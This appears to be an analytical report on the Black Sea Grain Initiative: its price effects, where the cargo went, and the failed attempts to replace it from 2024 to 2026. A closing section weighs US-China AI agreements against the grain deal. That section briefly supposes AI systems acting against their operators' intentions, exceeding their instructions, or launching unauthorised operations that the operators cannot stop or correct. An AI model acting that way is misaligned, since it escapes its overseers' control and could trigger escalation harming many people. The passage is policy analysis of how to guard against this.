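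Traders therefore thought that wheat prices that autumn would be at least 6 per cent higher without the deal. They may have thought the difference would be larger, since some of them must have expected Russia to come back. But the price jump also reflected fear of a wider war at sea, which could have stopped exports of Russian wheat as well as Ukrainian.

Martins (2024), in *Short‐term market impact of Black Sea Grain Initiative on four grain markets*, looked for abnormal returns, meaning price changes beyond what the market's usual behaviour would predict. Prices fell significantly around the signing, the departure of the first ship and the extensions, and rose when Russia refused to renew. These short-term reactions show that the news mattered to traders, but not how long the effect lasted.

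Steinbach and Yildirim (2024), in *Grain Futures Market Response to the Black Sea Grain Initiative*, used a longer window of six weeks on either side of each event. They compared Chicago futures prices with those in the same weeks of earlier years. They chose those years by searching about 1.4 million combinations for the one whose prices had moved most like those of 2022 before the deal. Wheat was on average 15.6 per cent cheaper in the six weeks after the deal took effect than in the six weeks before, but only 4.2 per cent below the level expected from the earlier years. Maize was 7.8 per cent above its expected level, although more Ukrainian maize should have made it cheaper.

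The 4.2 per cent estimate is not robust. When Steinbach and Yildirim assumed that prices would otherwise have kept falling as they had before the signing, wheat came out 20.6 per cent higher than expected, an implausibly large effect for the deal. They think the true effect lies between the two estimates, but that range allows almost any answer. As a check, they ran the method on 2007, when there was no grain deal, and found a 2.1 per cent effect on wheat. This was not statistically significant, but it is half the size of their main estimate.

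Their two main conclusions are also in tension. They argue that traders anticipated the deal, and that it was not the main reason prices fell. But if traders anticipated it, the deal caused some of the fall before July, which a comparison centred on July would miss. Goyal and Steinbach (2023), in *Agricultural commodity markets in the wake of the black sea grain initiative*, date the start of the fall to the opening of the Solidarity Lanes in May. The new land routes could explain that timing, but so could growing hopes of a deal at sea, and the dates are not enough to separate the two effects.

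Russia's exit in July 2023 had a small and brief effect on prices. A second paper by Steinbach and Yildirim (2024), *Agricultural commodity market response to Russia's withdrawal from the grain deal*, found that the futures prices of seven farm commodities rose by 1.1 per cent within seven trading days, which could have been chance. But wheat had its largest one-day rise since February 2022 when Russian missiles hit Ukrainian grain terminals just after the exit, according to IFPRI. The first Steinbach and Yildirim paper found that the spike lasted about two weeks, until traders could see that grain was still getting out through the Danube ports.

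This does not show that the deal never mattered. The corridor was already almost empty when Russia closed it, so the closure took very little grain off the market. Stopping the trade in October 2022, when it was running at 4.2 million tonnes a month, would have removed far more.

The largest estimate comes from a statistical analysis of world prices by Poursina, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), *Economic impacts of the Black Sea Grain Initiative*. They found that the deal lowered the price of wheat by 7.9 per cent. They valued this at 21.48 billion dollars, compared with the roughly 116 billion that the invasion had cost the wheat and maize markets. They found no economically meaningful effect on maize, even though it made up half the cargo. The likely reason, according to Steinbach and Yildirim, is that Russia and Ukraine together supply about 24 per cent of the world wheat market but less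 than 13 per cent of the maize market, so traders had more reason to fear for wheat supplies if the whole Black Sea closed.

USC CREATE's *Disruptions of Ukrainian and Russian Grain Exports Cost World $1.6 Billion* describes a model that gives a far smaller sum. It estimates that world GDP would have been another $590 million lower in the first year of the war without the deal. The two sums probably differ so much because they measure different things. World GDP includes both the gains from cheaper wheat for an importer such as Egypt and the losses for a farmer in Kansas.

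Together, the studies suggest that the deal made wheat perhaps 4 to 8 per cent cheaper for part of the time it was in force and had little effect on the price of maize. That would have helped countries that depend on imported wheat. But the effect is much too small to explain most of the fall in the food price index, which also covers meat, milk and sugar.

### Who bought the grain

China was the largest buyer, with almost 8 million tonnes, mainly of maize and sunflower meal, according to a United Nations review of the deal (2023). Spain came next with about 6 million tonnes, then Turkey with 3.2 million. Egypt bought 1.6 million tonnes and Bangladesh 1.1 million. Among the poorest countries, Ethiopia received 280,000 tonnes, Yemen 260,000 and Afghanistan 130,000.

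The UN said that 57 per cent of the food shipped under the deal went to developing countries, while Putin counted only the poorest countries and said they got 3 or 4 per cent of the same shipments.

| Group of countries | Share of all cargo | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | 57% | China, Turkey, Egypt |
| Low and lower-middle income | 20% | Egypt, Bangladesh, Tunisia |
| Least developed countries | 6% | Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Yemen |
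| Low income | 2.5% | Ethiopia, Yemen, Afghanistan |

The UN's "developing" group includes China and Turkey, which together took about 34 per cent of all the cargo. The rest of the developing world received about 23 per cent. Bangladesh is in the "least developed" category, which the UN defines by more than income, but not in the World Bank's "low income" category. Its purchases account for nearly all of the difference between the least developed countries' share of the cargo (6 per cent) and the low-income countries' share (2.5 per cent).

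Putin changed his definition of the poorest countries over time. In September 2022 he said only two of 87 ships had gone to them, carrying food for UN aid programmes to Yemen and Djibouti. The two ships held 60,000 tonnes, or 3 per cent of the grain, PortNews reported. His count for the poorest countries left out seven ships that had gone to Egypt. JCC data from the same month showed 30 per cent of the grain reaching low and lower-middle income countries, according to International Business Times' *Putin Says Ukraine Grain Going To EU, Not Developing World*. In November 2022 Putin put the poorest countries' share at 4 per cent and the EU's at 46 per cent, TASS reported, and in July 2023 he again put the poorest countries' share at about 3 per cent.

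If anything, Putin slightly understated how much of the grain went to richer countries. At his summit with African leaders on 27 July 2023, he told them that more than 70 per cent of the cargo had gone to countries with high and above-average incomes, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Replace Ukrainian Grain at No Expense for African Countries* (2023). On the World Bank's definition of a poor country, the share was 80 per cent in the UN's data. He was wrong to add that the cargo went mainly to the EU, because Western Europe took about 40 per cent of the total and China was the biggest single customer. His claim in September 2022 that almost all the grain went to EU countries was false even by his own count, in which the EU had received 30 of the 87 ships.

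The total cargo is a poor guide to who ate the food. Rich countries feed much of their maize to animals, while wheat is a staple for people in much of the developing world. UNCTAD's *A Trade Hope* (2022) found that by October 2022, 68 per cent of the maize had gone to developed countries, but 66 per cent of the wheat had gone to developing ones. It also warned that buyers may process grain or sell it on, so the first port is not always the final destination. Turkey, for instance, exports a lot of pasta.

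#### Compared with before the war

Ukraine also sold grain to rich countries before the invasion, so it is fairer to ask whether the deal changed where the grain went. The United Nations published that comparison two days before the deal ended, using the World Bank's income groups.

| Share of exports by buyers' income | Low | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat before the war (2017–2021) | 6% | 54% | 29% | 12% |
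| Wheat under the grain deal | 9% | 34% | 19% | 38% |
| Maize before the war (2017–2021) | 0% | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| Maize under the grain deal | 0% | 10% | 42% | 49% |

The poorest countries' share of Ukraine's wheat rose slightly under the deal, and the UN could truthfully say in June 2023 that the least developed countries were getting about a fifth of it, much as before the war. But that statement left out lower-middle income countries, whose share fell from more than half to a third, while the share going to high-income countries tripled.

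Russia had a better argument here than the one Putin usually made. The older figures cover all of Ukraine's export routes and the newer ones only three ports, so the comparison is not exact, but that difference alone is unlikely to account for such a large shift. The UN's figures don't show why it happened. One plausible cause is Russia's own record harvest. Russian wheat sells mostly to the Middle East and Africa and may have replaced Ukrainian wheat there, in which case those countries were still getting wheat.

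### Whether grain sold to Spain helps Yemen

The UN answered Putin that exports to any country, rich or poor, can calm world markets. A Spanish pig farmer who can't get Ukrainian maize buys Brazilian or American maize instead, so other buyers of that maize have to pay more. Ukrainian maize unloaded in Spain therefore keeps prices lower for those buyers, even if they receive none of it themselves.

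This argument is economically sound, and Poursina and colleagues give it some support. They found that the countries outside Ukraine that benefited most were mostly in the developing world, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, although China and Spain had bought far more of the cargo. But the argument holds only to the extent that the deal lowered prices, and the evidence for that is much better for wheat than for maize. About 90 per cent of the maize went to high and upper-middle income countries. If those shipments barely changed the world price, as the same study found, then maize, the largest part of the cargo, did little for poor countries either directly or through lower prices.

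Grynspan went further in October 2022, claiming that the deal had kept more than 100 million people out of poverty. She cited a World Bank estimate that each 1 per cent rise in food prices can push 10 million people into poverty. By that estimate, the deal alone would have had to lower food prices by more than 10 per cent. None of the studies finds an effect that large even for wheat, which accounts for only part of what people spend on food.

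Lower world prices also did not always lower prices in shops. Importers pay in dollars, so a country whose currency is falling can pay more for wheat even as the dollar price drops. FSIN's *GRFC 2023 Mid-Year Update* (2023), from a network that tracks food crises, also cites expensive farm inputs and rising public debt. In 39 of the 73 countries and territories it followed, food prices rose slightly more slowly in the first half of 2023. In another 20, domestic food prices continued to rise. Egypt had one of the largest increases, despite receiving more of the deal's grain than any other country in Africa.

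The UN's World Food Programme shipped 725,167 tonnes of wheat through the corridor to Afghanistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen. That was 8 per cent of the wheat and about 2 per cent of all the cargo. Low-income countries received roughly 820,000 tonnes in total from the deal, so most of what reached them probably came as aid, which does not depend on what people can pay.

If the ports had stayed shut, the World Food Programme could have bought its wheat elsewhere. But its deputy head, Carl Skau, stressed that Ukrainian wheat was good and competitively priced (UN News, *World entering a ‘humanitarian doom loop’, warns UN food aid official*), and with a fixed budget, more expensive wheat means fewer people fed. The programme had also become more dependent on Ukraine, which supplied half its wheat in 2021, before the invasion, and 80 per cent in 2023 up to July, when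 Russia closed the corridor.

Putin offered to replace the lost grain by giving Burkina Faso, Zimbabwe, Mali, Somalia, the Central African Republic and Eritrea 25,000 to 50,000 tonnes of Russian grain each. Even the maximum total of 300,000 tonnes is less than half of what the World Food Programme had shipped under the deal, and Somalia was the only one of the six countries that had received any of those shipments.

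## Attempts to replace the deal, 2024 to 2026

Since Russia left the grain deal, mediators have made three serious attempts to get a new agreement on shipping, but none has produced a working one. Turkey had an agreed text in March 2024. The United States announced a truce at sea in March 2025. In the second half of 2026, Turkey, India, Egypt, the United States and the UN joined another effort.

The 2026 effort is the best test of the rival accounts. The mediators again had importing countries behind them, as Harland recommends. Russia and Ukraine could also stop each other's exports, which should have given both a reason to hold back.

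### The text that Ukraine dropped in 2024

In April 2024 Reuters reported, citing four people familiar with the talks, that Russia and Ukraine had negotiated through Turkey for two months and agreed on a text. The UN had encouraged Turkey to mediate. Each side would promise not to attack, seize or search merchant ships in the Black Sea that were empty or had declared a non-military cargo. Ukraine did not want to sign, but it agreed that Erdogan could announce the deal on 30 March, the day before Turkey's local elections. Ukraine then backed out at the last minute, and Reuters gave no firm reason.

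One possible reason is that a Russian promise would have added little. In February, Ukraine had shipped 5.2 million tonnes of farm goods through its own corridor, more than the grain deal carried in any month. In return for that promise, Ukraine would have given up its threat to merchant ships serving Novorossiysk, which probably helped keep Russia careful. Kyiv may have had other reasons.

Russia's position had also changed. In 2022 it had insisted on inspecting every ship, but the new text required only a cargo declaration. Russia probably accepted that because it now had ships of its own to protect.

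### The American understandings of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, after separate talks with each side in Saudi Arabia, the White House published two statements, one about Ukraine and one about Russia. As with the mirror agreements of 2022, the main promise was the same in both. Each country had agreed to keep the Black Sea safe for shipping, to "eliminate the use of force" there and to stop merchant ships from serving military ends. In the statement about Russia, the United States also promised to help Russian food and fertilizer exports return to the world market, lower the cost of insuring ships, and improve access to ports and payment systems.

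The Kremlin then published its own version, with conditions. The truce would begin only after Western governments lifted sanctions on Rosselkhozbank and other banks in the food trade and reconnected them to SWIFT. Russia also wanted restrictions lifted on food and fertilizer companies, their insurers, Russian-flagged ships in that trade, and imports of farm machinery. Russia had made most of these demands in 2023. The Kremlin's version also brought back inspections of merchant ships.

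Zelensky replied that the truce did not depend on sanctions relief and took effect immediately. His defence minister, Rustem Umerov, added that Ukraine would treat any movement of Russian warships out of the eastern Black Sea as a violation. The two governments had agreed to the same wording but disagreed about when it took effect and what would violate it.

SWIFT is based in Belgium and follows EU law, so the decision on SWIFT was the EU's. The European Commission said that one of the main conditions for easing sanctions was the unconditional withdrawal of Russian troops from Ukraine. The truce never took effect. Washington could offer more than the UN could in 2022, because it could lift its own sanctions, but Russia was again asking for something the mediator could not deliver.

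### The truce offer of August 2026

Lavrov ruled out a return to the grain deal on 22 July 2026, early in the blockade and three days after a Russian strike killed ten sailors off Odesa. He said that nobody had proposed reviving the deal and that Russia was not discussing it. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, he complained that the parties had carried out the deal's principles only in Ukraine's interest, and that the UN had played a rather unseemly role.

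Turkey called for a pause in attacks on merchant ships in early August. On 13 August a source told Reuters that Ukraine had proposed, through a third party, that both countries stop attacking civilian targets in the Black Sea (MarineLink, *Ukraine Offers Russia Truce in Black Sea*, 2026). At the time, a Ukrainian attack had put all three terminals at Novorossiysk out of action. Wheat prices on the Paris exchange slipped from a two-week high on the news, which suggests that some traders thought a truce was possible.

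Zakharova rejected the idea the next day. She saw no grounds for "half-measures" that would give Kyiv "temporary breathing space", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Calls for Black Sea Ceasefire* (2026). She was responding to Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, who had said that Ankara had proposed a moratorium to both sides. Zakharova said Russia had received nothing formal from Turkey, and a deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, had just said much the same about truce proposals in general. These statements may have been literally true, since Ukraine's offer went through an intermediary. But Zakharova objected to any partial truce, so a formal proposal would probably not have changed the answer.

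### Turkey's draft and the meeting in New York

Turkey sent Moscow and Kyiv a draft memorandum of understanding in September, a Turkish diplomat told AFP. The Maritime Executive's *Turkey Proposes an Expanded "Grain Initiative" to End Black Sea Strikes* describes its terms. Ships serving Ukraine would have safe passage along the western side of the Black Sea, as in 2022. Russian shipping would get its own protected route along the southern and eastern edges, including a stretch through Turkish and Georgian territorial waters.

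The second route corrected the worst weakness of the 2022 package, under which Russia let Ukraine's ships through and waited for Western banks and governments to supply its reward. Under the Turkish draft, Ukraine itself would provide the reward by not attacking Russian ships. Each country would be trading something it controlled and could stop if the other cheated.

The Turkish Agricultural Diplomacy Group, a private body, suggested going further, with a ban on attacks on grain silos and terminals, a system to register and verify ships, and war-risk insurance backed by the Turkish government. These measures would have helped persuade shipowners to send their ships back. A truce by itself would not do that, because shipowners also have to trust it.

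In late September, officials from Turkey, the United States, Europe, India and Egypt met privately during the UN General Assembly. They discussed a "narrowly defined and reciprocal arrangement" to free commercial shipping and protect ports and energy infrastructure, according to a document described in the Bloomberg report on gCaptain. Turkey and the UN arranged for talks in Russia and Ukraine in early October, with envoys from the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue as mediators. The talks were to put the concerns of countries hit by food prices first, in the hope that those countries' distance from the war would help. The plan again relied on outside-in mediation and involved several of the same mediators.

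By then Ukraine was dealing with several sets of proposals. Its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, described four of them in *Russia rejects limited Black Sea truce* (Hürriyet Daily News).

| Sponsor | Subject of the proposal |
|---|---|
| Turkey | Safe shipping, above all for grain |
| Egypt | Safe shipping for grain |
| India | Food and energy together |
| United States | A halt to attacks on energy infrastructure |

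On 7 October, Ukraine's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, named the full ceasefire that Ukraine had accepted in Saudi Arabia in 2025 as a fifth option, NV's *Turkiye working with Ukraine and Russia on partial Black Sea ceasefire* reported. He said it would still take effect if Russia agreed to it.

Having so many proposals may not have helped. By July 2022 the parties had a single plan before them. With four proposals of different scope, each government could favour the version that suited it and reject the rest.

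### Both sides link grain to something else

Putin and Peskov rejected a limited truce just as the October talks were due to start. On 1 October, at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual conference in Russia, Putin turned down an exchange in which Ukraine would stop hitting Russian oil refineries and Russia would stop hitting ships that served Ukraine. He said any negotiations had to respect both sides' interests. Peskov said the next day that "piecemeal arrangements cannot bring us closer to a peaceful settlement". He said he knew of the Turkish-UN initiative but had no details. He also said Russia was open to discussing security at sea with Turkey, India and Egypt, though no concrete talks were under way.

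Kyiv also tied the Black Sea to energy. Sybiha said at about the same time that Ukraine would accept a truce covering both, "but only in that combination". Taken at face value, this meant that Ukraine would not have accepted a repeat of the grain deal on its own either. Tykhyi was more flexible a few days later, listing the two Black Sea proposals as separate options that Kyiv was ready for.

The link made sense for Ukraine. Winter was coming and Russia was bombing its power stations. Ukraine's attacks on Russian refineries were among its best means of pressure, so it wanted something worth as much in return for stopping them. But each added subject gave Russia another reason to refuse, and made a narrow deal much wider.

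Turkey kept trying for a more limited agreement. On 13 October its ambassador to NATO, Basat Öztürk, said Turkey was seeking a "temporary partial ceasefire" to protect commercial ships with civilian cargo. On 26 October Alexander Alimov, the Russian diplomat who saw no prospect of reviving the grain deal, also said that Moscow was considering proposals from various countries, according to The Moscow Times.

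Zelensky met Erdogan in Istanbul on 31 October. They agreed to work towards reviving the initiative, and Erdogan said he would raise the matter with Russia, whose consent was still needed. The Hürriyet Daily News headline, *Erdoğan, Zelensky agree to revive Black Sea grain initiative*, overstates this outcome. Erdogan also condemned attacks on civilian ships "regardless of who carries them out", a criticism of both Russia and Ukraine.

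### The Crimean Bridge and the last refusal

Ukraine struck the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea on several days from 16 November, and part of the roadway collapsed. On 19 November, after a summit in Shenzhen, China, Putin told reporters that he had earlier raised the idea of ceasefires for energy sites and merchant shipping with his Security Council. He had asked its members to think it over "in the hope that, perhaps, we might be able to agree on something" (quoted in Zadorozhnyy 2026, *'We will not negotiate'*). He said that after the strikes, Russia would not negotiate about either.

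Putin called the bridge a civilian facility and, according to Xinhua, claimed that Russia had never moved military equipment, ammunition or oil across it. Zadorozhnyy describes it as a critical supply route for Russian forces in occupied territory. Russia also attacked bridges, hitting two in Kyiv with missiles on 17 November.

The bridge cannot be the main reason for Russia's refusal, because Moscow had already refused in August, September and October, but it may have ended a genuine reconsideration. Nobody outside the Kremlin can check what Putin told his Security Council. However, on 27 November Sybiha said that Russia wanted a truce at sea to cover oil exports, as Xinhua's *Ukraine proposes Black Sea ceasefire, awaits Russia's response* (2026) reported. This suggests that Russia had been bargaining, because a government with no interest in a truce has little reason to argue about which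 cargoes it would cover, unless it is looking for terms that the other side will reject.

On 23 November, four days after Putin's remarks, Turkey told the UN Security Council that it was developing a mechanism for safe passage based on its experience with the grain deal. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye draws up plan to secure Black Sea shipping* also reports that Luke Lindberg, the head of the World Food Programme, warned the Council that about 10 million tons of Russian and Ukrainian wheat, enough to feed some 44 million people, might not reach world markets in 2026. By mid-October the number of wheat and maize ships passing through the Bosporus was 63 per cent below the previous year's. Lindberg offered to arrange humanitarian grain shipments from both countries, a smaller idea than any of the truce proposals.

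By the time Ukraine made its last offer, on 27 November, it had separated grain from energy. The truce would cover only farm exports. Kyiv would discuss oil only as part of a wider agreement to stop attacks on energy, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti and the Ukrainian news agency UNN. *Ukraine Proposes Black Sea Cease-Fire to Protect Grain Exports* (Good, 2026) reported that Sybiha thanked India, Turkey and Egypt for their mediation. He also claimed that more than 30 million tons of food were at risk. That looks too high as an estimate of lost exports, since his own government expected them to fall by roughly 13 million tonnes this season.

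Zakharova answered on 2 December that there would be no truce with Ukraine, in the Black Sea or anywhere else. According to the newspaper Kommersant, she referred to Putin's statement in Shenzhen and said it was a pity that Sybiha had not understood it.

### Russia's reasons

Russia's best argument, and a sound one, is that the food truce Kyiv last offered would be unequal, even though both sides would promise to leave grain ships alone. Farm goods are Ukraine's main export, so the truce would protect most of what Ukraine has to sell by sea. Russia also exports a lot of oil through the Black Sea, and Ukraine could go on attacking the tankers.

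Ukraine answers that oil pays for the invasion in a way that wheat does not. Both positions are reasonable for a country at war, but a truce for food alone favours Ukraine, and adding oil would take away one of Ukraine's best weapons.

The objection to "half-measures" is weaker, though it has some military logic. Export earnings help Ukraine pay for the war, and a pause in attacks on its coast would let it move air defences elsewhere. A pause would also give Russia relief from Ukrainian drones, so Moscow must think that Ukraine needs it more. That is plausible, because Russia can send some of its grain through the Baltic. But if Russia objected only to partial measures, it should have been willing to consider a full ceasefire, and it had not accepted that either. Meduza's *No territorial concessions, retaliation for Crimean Bridge strikes, and Europeans are invited* (2026) reports that Putin's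 terms for a settlement require everyone to recognise "the realities on the ground" and rule out Russian concessions on territory.

Moscow also points to the record of the grain deal. In early September, BlackSeaNews reported, Grushko said any return to the deal would depend on Western sanctions policy, because in Russia's view the other side had never met the conditions on Russian exports. Russia had made the same complaint in 2023, and it was partly fair. That month Lavrov called a return "completely unacceptable and unrealistic" and, according to the Moscow news channel Moskva 24, accused Ukraine of systematically using civilian ships to carry weapons. That accusation was unfair, since Russian inspectors had searched those ships for a year, apparently without finding weapons.

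Another reason Peskov gave was that Russia would keep trying to stop arms, ammunition and fuel from reaching Ukraine by sea. Inspections could largely address that concern, as they did in 2022, and a truce for grain ships would not have to cover fuel tankers.

### 2022 and 2026 compared

| Condition | July 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gain from safe shipping | Almost all Ukraine's | Shared, but Ukraine has fewer other routes |
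| Pressure from importing countries | African Union, Egypt, Turkey and others | Turkey, Egypt and India, each with a proposal |
| Wheat prices | Falling from a peak in the spring | Three-year high in August, slightly lower in September |
| Offer to Russia | UN help with food and fertilizer exports | Safety for some of its own shipping |
| Threat to the other side's merchant ships | Mainly from Russia | From both |
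| Experience of a deal | None | One collapse, which each side blames on the other |

Several of these conditions looked more favourable in 2026 than in 2022. Russia now stood to gain directly from safe shipping, because its southern ports had lost most of their grain trade. Ukraine could also punish a violation, which it could hardly do in 2022.

Prices created less pressure than the headlines suggested. Wheat futures were at a three-year high in 2026, but no higher than in the summer of 2023, when wheat had already lost more than half its 2022 price. Importing countries were worried by bad harvests elsewhere and a strong El Niño, the Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall in many farming regions, but prices were still lower than in spring 2022.

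The offers to Russia also fell short of its demands. Bloomberg described its conditions in the autumn as some sanctions relief and significant military concessions from Ukraine, and none of the reported proposals included either. In 2022 Russia had accepted a promise of help with its exports, but in 2025 it wanted the sanctions lifted before the truce began. The change is a natural result of the first deal, in which Russia carried out its side first and then complained that the promised help never came.

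Ukraine had its own reasons to distrust Russia, which had slowed the inspections, closed Pivdennyi to new ships, left the deal, and bombed the ports within days of leaving. But distrust alone had not prevented the 2022 deal. Russia struck Odesa the day after the signing, and the ships still sailed.

### Whether pressure from importing countries is enough

In 2026, Egypt and India not only appealed to Moscow but each put forward a plan. Both are large countries that Russia wants as partners, and Peskov named them as governments Russia was willing to talk to. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue was again involved, and the mediators again built the coalition before the talks. Russia still refused, as it had when African leaders were about to visit in July 2023.

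A defender of Harland's theory could reply that the pressure was mild. The importing countries offered proposals, and there is no sign that any of them threatened to penalize Russia for refusing. In late November Istanbul was preparing to host a Turkish-Russian business forum, with a trade target of 100 billion dollars. Heavier pressure might have worked better, though governments that buy Russian grain, gas or weapons would have to harm their own interests to apply it.

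It was also harder to direct pressure at one country. In 2022 Russia was plainly the country keeping Ukraine's grain in port. By August 2026 both countries were attacking merchant ships, and Zakharova could accuse Ukraine of "brazen acts of terrorism" without mentioning Russia's attacks. Erdogan appealed to both sides equally, which spread the blame that had once fallen almost entirely on Russia.

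Importing countries probably got Russia to consider their plans. Russian officials kept saying that they were open to dialogue, and Putin says he took the idea to his Security Council. The same kind of pressure succeeded in 2022, but it came with a side payment and a deal that Russia could leave after 120 days, so that success did not show that pressure alone was enough.

### Whether mutual vulnerability produces restraint

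Russia and Ukraine mostly held back from attacking each other's ships in 2024, which seemed to support the claim that two countries will spare each other's ships if both have ships to lose. In 2026 each could do the other more harm than before, yet both attacked until the trade nearly stopped.

One reason is that a threat restrains a country only while it has something left to protect. By the autumn of 2026, most of the two countries' Black Sea grain exports had stopped. To restore them, both countries had to stop attacking at about the same time, and shipowners had to be confident that the attacks would not resume. That is much harder to arrange than continuing to observe an unspoken truce.

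Both countries also had to weigh the losses against their other aims in the war. Ukraine placed a high value on cutting off Crimea and damaging Russia's oil trade, as Russia did on closing Odesa. Either country could continue without believing that it was winning at sea, as long as it believed that the other would suffer more or give in sooner. Putin suggested in September that Russia's retaliatory strikes had prompted Ukraine's truce offers. If he believed that, each new offer from Kyiv would have encouraged him to keep attacking.

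This fits Zartman's theory of ripeness. Both sides were being hurt at sea, which was not true in 2022, but the theory also requires leaders to believe that they cannot escape the stalemate by escalating. In November, Putin was promising that Russia's response to the bridge attack would be "far more painful" than the attack itself.

Each time, the side that felt stronger at sea refused. Ukraine dropped the 2024 text when its own corridor was busier than the grain deal's had ever been, and Russia turned down the 2026 offers when Odesa was shut and Russian grain was moving through the Baltic. A mediator would need to find a moment when both governments doubt they can do better alone, and such moments have been rare in the Black Sea since 2022.

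## Whether enemies at war could strike a similar bargain on AI safety

AI is harder to exempt from a war than grain because armies use it to fight. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported.

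Most proposals for AI agreements between rivals concern the United States and China, which are at peace. How these proposals would fare in a war can only be inferred, and the grain deal is useful for this because Russia and Ukraine fought each other throughout it.

The grain deal came about partly because both sides gained something from it and the blockade hurt countries whose support they both wanted. It also helped that ships could carry grain without changing the fighting on land, and that either side could leave after 120 days, so signing carried little risk.

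Three possible AI deals can be tested against these conditions. In the first, each state promises that a person, never an AI system, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the second, each warns the other of a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The third would cap the compute (the chips and data centres) that either side may use to train a single AI model.

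| Deal | What a party gives up militarily | What it gains | Side payment, and who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Automatic retaliation if its leaders are dead or cut off | Less risk that enemy software starts a nuclear war | Probably none needed |
| Warning of a loss of control | Secrecy about a failed system | Less risk of retaliation for an attack nobody ordered | A delay before retaliating, which the enemy controls |
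| Cap on the largest training runs | Better models for cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons design | Slower improvement in the enemy's models | Chips or sanctions relief for the side that is behind, mostly in the hands of the other side's government |

### Where US-China talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two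 years without one.

After Xi's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their separate statements, which have nearly the same wording. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese statement used the word AI and said the exchange would take place in November, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

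The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

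Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

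Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far they have agreed to talk, to set up a way of warning each other, and to keep people involved in military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit the models that either country may build.

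### Human control of nuclear launches

The nuclear promise is the easiest of the three to imagine surviving a war. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that agreements may be easier to reach where AI meets nuclear weapons than on other uses of AI. Governments have found it fairly easy to disavow software that launches a nuclear weapon by itself, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. The Lima statement was also a narrow promise made while wider talks were stalled. China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months beforehand, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

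A promise not to let a machine decide when to launch weapons is easy to keep in peacetime, because few leaders want to hand over that decision. War could make it harder. A government that expected a strike on its capital might want weapons that would fire even if nobody was left to give the order, and the promise would rule those out. Even so, each side would gain a lot from the other's restraint, since software that mistook a false alarm for an attack could kill millions of people in both countries, so neither should need anything else in return.

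Like the grain deal, the promise does not restrict the rest of the war. Its weakness is its wording, which sources describe differently. GZERO Media and Asia Society mention only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe the Lima agreement as also committing both countries to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The narrower version better fits later events. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February that both countries showed signs of putting more AI into nuclear and related systems.

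Under the narrower version, software could sort the radar warnings, rank the possible replies and leave a president a few minutes to approve one. The president would still decide, but based mostly on what the software had selected. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy. The grain deal had a similar ambiguity, because it protected port facilities "engaged" in the trade and the two sides could read "engaged" differently.

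The wider promise from Shenzhen is vaguer still. Bessent first described it as covering any military decision that involves AI, and then as a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. I doubt either army would keep to the first version for long in a war, because a drone that has lost its radio link must choose its own target or fail.

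Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes a more promising addition, which is that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An army could still attack if a person gave the order. It would lose some speed, but in return its own nuclear command would be less likely to be attacked by a program that had malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions.

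### Warning the enemy about a loss of control

Suppose one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious network activity, and another country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Jiang proposes a military hotline for such cases, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

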